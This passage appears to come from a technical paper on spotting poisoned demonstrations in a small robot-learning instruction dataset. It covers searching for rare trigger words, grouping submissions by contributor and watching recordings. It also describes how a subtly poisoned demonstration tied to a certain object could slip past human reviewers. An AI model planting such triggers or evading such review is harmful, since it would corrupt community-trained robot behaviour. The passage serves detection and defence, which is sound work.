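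For word triggers, the team can list words that appear in only a few instructions and watch the demonstrations that go with them. In a set with 320 ordinary instructions, a word that appears in three others is easy to find, unless each contributor writes in a different style. Grouping the results by contributor also helps because, as Bühler and Schutera point out, open robotics projects rely on trust in what the community submits.

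People can also watch the recordings. This is realistic for a small project, since 323 demonstrations of 20 seconds each take less than two hours, but impossible for a collection of a million. Even a careful reviewer would miss a demonstration that carries out the instruction correctly but teaches the robot a slightly worse way to do it whenever a certain object is on the table. The object, the movement and the result would all look normal, and only a comparison with many other demonstrations could show that the object and the movement appear together too often.
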